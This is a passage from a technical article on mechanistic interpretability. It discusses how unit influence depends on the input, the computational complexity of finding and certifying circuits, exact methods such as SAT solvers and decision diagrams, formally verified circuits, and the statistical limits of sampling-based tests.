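To check that their method could detect real differences, the same researchers trained small transformers on a task that resembles the selector. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or give an answer it memorized during training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged the memorized answers but not copying.

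In these six models, circuits for the two cues overlapped by 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches with the same cue. Connections found for only one cue gave no benefit on the other. The influence of these components depends on the input, and the transfer test detected this dependence. The result doesn't show how common such selectors are in language models, because the researchers designed the task to require two routes and kept only the models that had separated them.

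The study therefore supports claims that influence depends on the input when the relevant connections fail to transfer, as they did between cues, but gives little support to such claims about word frequency. The researchers did not test individual positions or features inside components, where Haklay and colleagues and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* report differences.

Dividing data into groups can also correct errors caused by pooling. When the researchers pooled all five Pythia models, the share of connections common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size. Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01, so the pooled figure mostly reflected differences between the models. Pooling different kinds of inputs can cause the same error.

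### Predicting effects on new inputs

Researchers can choose between a single score and a more detailed report by testing which better predicts the effect of an intervention on new inputs. They would measure a unit's effect on one group of inputs and summarize it separately as an overall mean, a mean for each class, a short rule, and a fitted influence map. They would then use each summary to predict the effect on every new input before running the intervention.

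For h₁ in the selector, the overall mean predicts a change of 1/2 on every input, while the true value is always 0 or 1. The mean therefore has a squared error of 0.25, while the rule "s = 1" has an error of 0. If s is 1 on only 1 per cent of inputs and the researcher has updated the mean to 0.01, its average squared error is 0.0099, much closer to the rule's, although its error on the rare inputs with s = 1 is 0.98. A fair test should therefore report errors on rare classes separately and include new inputs with a different mix of classes.

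The more detailed report will not always win, because each class mean rests on fewer measurements. Suppose we test N inputs, divided equally among K classes. Let W be the average variance of the effect within a class and B the variance of the class means. The expected squared errors on a new input are

- W + B + W/N for the overall mean,
- W + WK/N for the class means.

The class means predict better when B is greater than W(K − 1)/N. With 100 inputs and W = 1, two classes improve prediction if B exceeds 0.01, but 50 classes do so only if B exceeds 0.49. This is a practical reason to use a few classes, chosen with some evidence about what the network distinguishes.

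The existing studies come close to this test but don't perform it. Haklay and colleagues evaluated their circuits on new examples, and the Pythia study tested each band's connections on the other bands. Both measured the accuracy of whole groups of connections, so neither compared the predicted and actual effects of a unit on each input. A small extension of the Pythia experiment would allow this comparison. The researchers could predict the effect of ablating a component on each new prompt, once from the overall mean effect and once from the mean effect for the prompt's frequency band, and check whether using the band reduces the error. In the transformers with two cues, knowing the cue should reduce the error considerably.

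## What can be computed, estimated or certified

A rule such as "h₁ is observable when s = 1" applies to every input. With three binary inputs, we can confirm it by checking all eight combinations. But there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, so we can't check an image classifier this way. For such a classifier, an exact definition of influence is useful in practice only if we can evaluate it without running every input, or if an estimate is good enough.

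### Finding one input

To compute a Boolean difference without listing every input, we build two copies of the network that read the same input x. We force the unit to 0 in one copy and to 1 in the other, and connect the two outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs D(x). A *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can look for an input on which D(x) is 1.

The solver takes the circuit as a formula, so we give each gate a variable and add conditions that make it equal the gate's output. For y = h OR c, the conditions are (y OR NOT h), (y OR NOT c) and (h OR c OR NOT y). The solver tries a value for one variable, works out what follows, and records a new condition whenever it reaches a contradiction. In the running example, it would return some input with c = 0.

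If the solver proves that no such input exists, the unit has no influence for any input. A sample of test runs could never establish this. We can answer related questions by changing the formula slightly. Adding the condition h(x) = 1 limits the search to inputs on which zero ablation changes the output. To check the rule "s = 1", we search for an input on which D(x) and s differ. If none exists, the rule is correct on every input.

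Finding an input on which a unit h is observable can take extremely long. Given any formula f, we can build a circuit with output y = h AND f(x). The Boolean difference of y with respect to h is then f(x), so h is observable exactly on the inputs that satisfy f. This makes the problem *NP-complete*, which means that we can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. SAT solvers still handle many large formulas that arise in practice.

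### Counting all of them

A *binary decision diagram* represents the whole observability set. Each node tests one input variable and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at a 0 or a 1. For the third unit of the selector, D(x) is a XOR b. The top node tests a, and each branch leads to a node that tests b.

Once we have the diagram, we can calculate the unit's score from the bottom up, because each node's value is the weighted average of its branches' values. If a and b are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9, the two lower nodes have values 0.9 and 0.1, and the top node has 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If 0 and 1 are equally likely for each input, the same diagram gives 0.5. Building the diagram is the hard part, because its size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

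Counting the inputs in an observability set is harder than finding one. The count determines whether the set is empty, but finding one input gives little information about how many others there are. In the circuit y = h AND f(x), flipping h changes y exactly when f(x) = 1, so the size of h's observability set is the number of solutions of f. Counting solutions is the standard example of a *#P-complete* problem.

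### Networks that exact methods have handled

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled a small image classifier into a more compact relative of a decision diagram, with 5,900 nodes. The classifier took 256 black or white pixels as input, its neurons could output only 0 or 1, and it distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s with 98.74 per cent accuracy. The diagram showed that the output did not depend on one of the filters in the second layer, so that filter's observability set is empty over all 2²⁵⁶ images. They had trained the network with smooth activations and then replaced them with step functions, so the proof applies only to the converted network.

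An exact count over all possible images can still be unrepresentative of the images a network is meant to classify, because nearly all possible images look like noise. Shi and colleagues calculated how many pixels one must flip, on average, to change the decisions of two other networks. The averages were 11.77 and 3.62 over all possible images, but only 4.47 and 2.61 over test images of digits. The share of all possible images on which a unit is observable could be just as unrepresentative of the share among test images.

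*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore builds decision diagrams for a chosen region of inputs. It applies to *binarized* networks, in which both weights and activations have only two values. Each neuron checks whether at least k of its n inputs, some of them inverted, are 1. A diagram for one neuron needs on the order of k(n − k) nodes, and the program combines these diagrams layer by layer. It handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, whereas an earlier method had handled about 5 hidden neurons and 64 inputs.

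By 2025, researchers could also supply proofs that another program can check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave a SAT solver built-in support for binarized neurons and used it to count solutions approximately. Their counter adds random XOR conditions, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. If 20 conditions leave 9 solutions, the estimate is 9 × 2²⁰, or about 9.4 million. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

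A solver and a counter were each tested on 960 questions about whether small changes to an input could change a network's output. Without producing proofs, the solver answered all 960 in at most 75 seconds each, and the counter finished 868. When the programs produced proofs, a separate checker confirmed 124 of the 125 answers that no such change existed, and 827 of the 960 counts. The proofs also exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

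These questions concerned changes to the input rather than to internal units. Checking observability requires a second copy of everything after the unit but otherwise uses the same kinds of conditions, so the tools should work for networks of similar size. Yang and colleagues estimate that ordinary SAT encodings can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, and that solvers designed for binarized networks can handle thousands. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 neurons in its MLP blocks alone, and their activations are real numbers.

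### When the units are unknown too

So far, the unit was given and only the input was unknown, but circuit discovery also has to choose the units. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves how hard several such questions are for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made of plain layers of neurons. The last two rows of the table come from its results.

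| Question | Units | Inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given replacement change the output? | one, given | one, given | one extra run |
| Is the unit observable anywhere? | one, given | any | NP-complete |
| On how many inputs is it observable? | one, given | all | #P-complete |
| Can zeroing at most u neurons change the output? | unknown | one, given | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the network? | unknown | all | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

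Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed circuit may require a hard search over inputs. Finding a small group of neurons to patch for a given set of inputs is NP-complete. These problems remain hard in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues show that several standard kinds of approximation do not make them easy.

The proofs concern the worst case, so they do not rule out fast methods for particular networks. Researchers can translate the NP-complete questions into formulas and try a SAT solver. If they suspect a small set of units, they can also test every combination within it. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the mixed results of existing methods are evidence against this. That evidence is weak, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

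A less demanding goal is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which gives the right output but contains at least one neuron whose removal makes the output wrong. Suppose we put the neurons in some order and zero the first one, then the first two, and so on. If the full network gives the right output and the fully zeroed one does not, zeroing one more neuron must at some point change the output from right to wrong. Binary search finds such a neuron among 10,000 in only about 14 tests. That neuron and those after it form a quasi-minimal circuit.

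However, the breaking point depends on the order of removal. If a signal has two redundant copies, the circuit breaks when we remove the second, whichever copy that is. The test therefore shows that the neuron matters after the earlier removals, but it may not matter in the intact network.

### Many explanations that pass every test

More computing power would not settle every dispute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One network computed the XOR of two inputs using two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on all the validation data with the rest of the network removed.

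They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its values into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. An interpretation was valid if every gate's output followed correctly from the gates before it. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, and about 45,500 in total.

Starting from a hypothesis did not produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two algorithms for building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which swap values between runs. They found that 159 ways of matching neurons to steps passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

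As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only layers of three, three, three and one neurons, so the result provides little evidence about language models. Some of the circuits may also be larger versions of others, because a circuit did not have to be minimal to count as valid.

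Two researchers who test a statement such as "setting this neuron to 0 changes the output on (1, 0)" will get the same answer, so the results do not cast doubt on it. But the researchers can agree on every value of the downstream function and still choose different circuits. Belonging to one circuit that passes the tests is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on a unit. Belonging to every circuit that passes would be stronger evidence, but finding such units is hard in larger networks.

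### Circuits with guarantees

Most circuit tests use a finite list of inputs, so a slightly different input might break the circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that match the full network throughout a continuous region. Let h now stand for all the units outside the circuit. Their guarantee of *input robustness* fixes these units at a constant v, such as zero, and requires

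|g(z, v) − g(z, h(z))| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where δ is a chosen tolerance and g gives the logits. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around given images. *Patching robustness* instead fixes an input x and varies the replacement:

|g(x, h(z)) − g(x, h(x))| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

Either condition can be checked by placing the circuit next to a copy of the full network. The two receive the same input for the first condition and different inputs for the second. The program α,β-CROWN then calculates bounds on the difference between their outputs, much as the XOR gate compares two copies of a logic circuit. If the bounds are within δ, the condition holds for infinitely many inputs.

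The same query could certify that a single unit has little influence in the region. But a guarantee for a group of units does not extend to its members, because their effects can cancel, as they do when we flip both inputs of an XOR gate.

#### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways a circuit can be minimal. Their example has two inputs and six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x₂.

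| Term | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is only locally minimal because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone. Even subset-minimality, a strong guarantee, doesn't identify a unique set of important units, since {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal circuits but share no units.

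A simple search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that passes the check. It always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when they require both kinds of robustness, provided that the replacements cover the whole input region and that any mixture of unit values from different inputs is a state the network can reach. The second condition is demanding and fails, for example, when neuron values fill a disc, as in the earlier argument about patched values that do not fit their context.

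#### Results on image classifiers

Hadad and colleagues tested image classifiers that are standard in network verification research. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. For each dataset, they compared circuits checked only on sampled images with circuits that had to pass the proof. The table gives the results for input robustness.

| Dataset | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits robust across the region | Size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
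|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits were all robust by construction and needed only 1 to 3 more components on average. For patching, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean replacement were robust across the region. Circuits proven robust to patching were similar in size but took up to 90 minutes each.

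They also calculated a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. If replacing a group of components breaks the full network, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set that includes a member of every such group is therefore no larger than the smallest valid circuit. Some circuits from the simple search were this size, which proves they were as small as possible.

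The guarantees also depend on the verification program being correct. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers, and that ordinary neural networks still lack a fully verified proof checker like the one for binarized networks.

### What sampling can miss

Sampling works on a model of any size, since it only requires running the model. If a change set has probability p, the probability that n independent random inputs all miss it is

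(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the change set has probability p = 0.001, 1,000 random inputs all miss it with probability 0.37, and 3,000 all miss it with probability 0.05. In general, about 3/p inputs are enough to find at least one member with 95 per cent probability. If 1,000 random inputs show no effect, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the change set has a probability below about 0.003, but cannot conclude that it is empty.

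Suppose a unit feeds an OR gate that has 20 other independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The unit is observable only when all 20 are 0, which has a probability of about one in a million. A random search would need about 3 million inputs for a 95 per cent chance of finding this case. A SAT solver would find it almost at once, because requiring the unit to be observable forces each of the other inputs to 0.

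Sampling is better than exact counting for estimating how often a unit matters, because exact counting may never finish. Sampling also lets researchers choose the inputs, such as ordinary text, which would be difficult to describe in a logical formula.

### Certificates for averages

Researchers often check results during an experiment and stop when the answer seems clear. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this, because repeated checks make it more likely that a convincing result will appear by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid at every check.

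The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The certificate concerns the average score over those two distributions. For a sample size n fixed in advance, a standard result by Hoeffding gives a margin of

√(log(2/α) / 2n),

where α is the accepted probability of error. With 2,000 runs and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.030. To allow for any number of checks, Asiaee divides α among all possible sample sizes, which widens the margin to 0.070.

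A second method gives a narrower margin when scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rejects any value against which the gambler has reached 20.

Asiaee tested both methods on circuits for the recipient task in GPT-2 small. The score was the normalized recovery from activation patching, clipped to between 0 and 1. A circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting method needed 102 runs to certify that the true average was at least 0.90, while the method with the wider margin needed 1,875. After 2,000 runs, the betting method's margin was about 0.005.

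A certified average, like any other average, can hide complete failures on some prompts. Clipping the score also hides cases where a patch overshoots the clean result or makes the output worse than in the corrupted run.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the statistical margin. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a reduced model kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer of a digit classifier. The reduced model agreed with the original in 99.0 per cent of tests when each neuron's value had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by its value from another image, and in 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

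A researcher who tests many units also has to correct for choosing the best one. Asiaee's simplest correction divides α by the number of candidates. At a fixed sample size, this widens the Hoeffding margin by about half for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses only the accuracy of the estimate, not whether the chosen metric captures the mechanism.

### A test for language models

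Researchers can already get exact answers about a language model when the set of prompts is small enough to run in full. A template that takes two different names, an object and a place produces about 4 million prompts from 100 names, 20 objects and 20 places. A researcher could run GPT-2 small on all of them, with and without a replacement, and obtain the complete change set for that template. Proof methods become valuable when there are too many prompts to run, such as the 10³⁰ prompts produced by ten free positions with 1,000 possible words each.

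To show that exact methods carry over, researchers would need to certify a tight bound on a unit's effect over such a set, in a language model they had not converted or retrained. Suppose the largest effect a thorough search finds for an attention head is 0.5 logits. A proof that no prompt in the set produces an effect above 0.6 would place the head's maximum effect between 0.5 and 0.6, but a bound of 40 logits would be useless. Researchers could first compare the certified bound with the true maximum on a template small enough to run every prompt, then repeat the test on deeper models. If the gap grows quickly with each added layer, proofs will remain limited to small networks.
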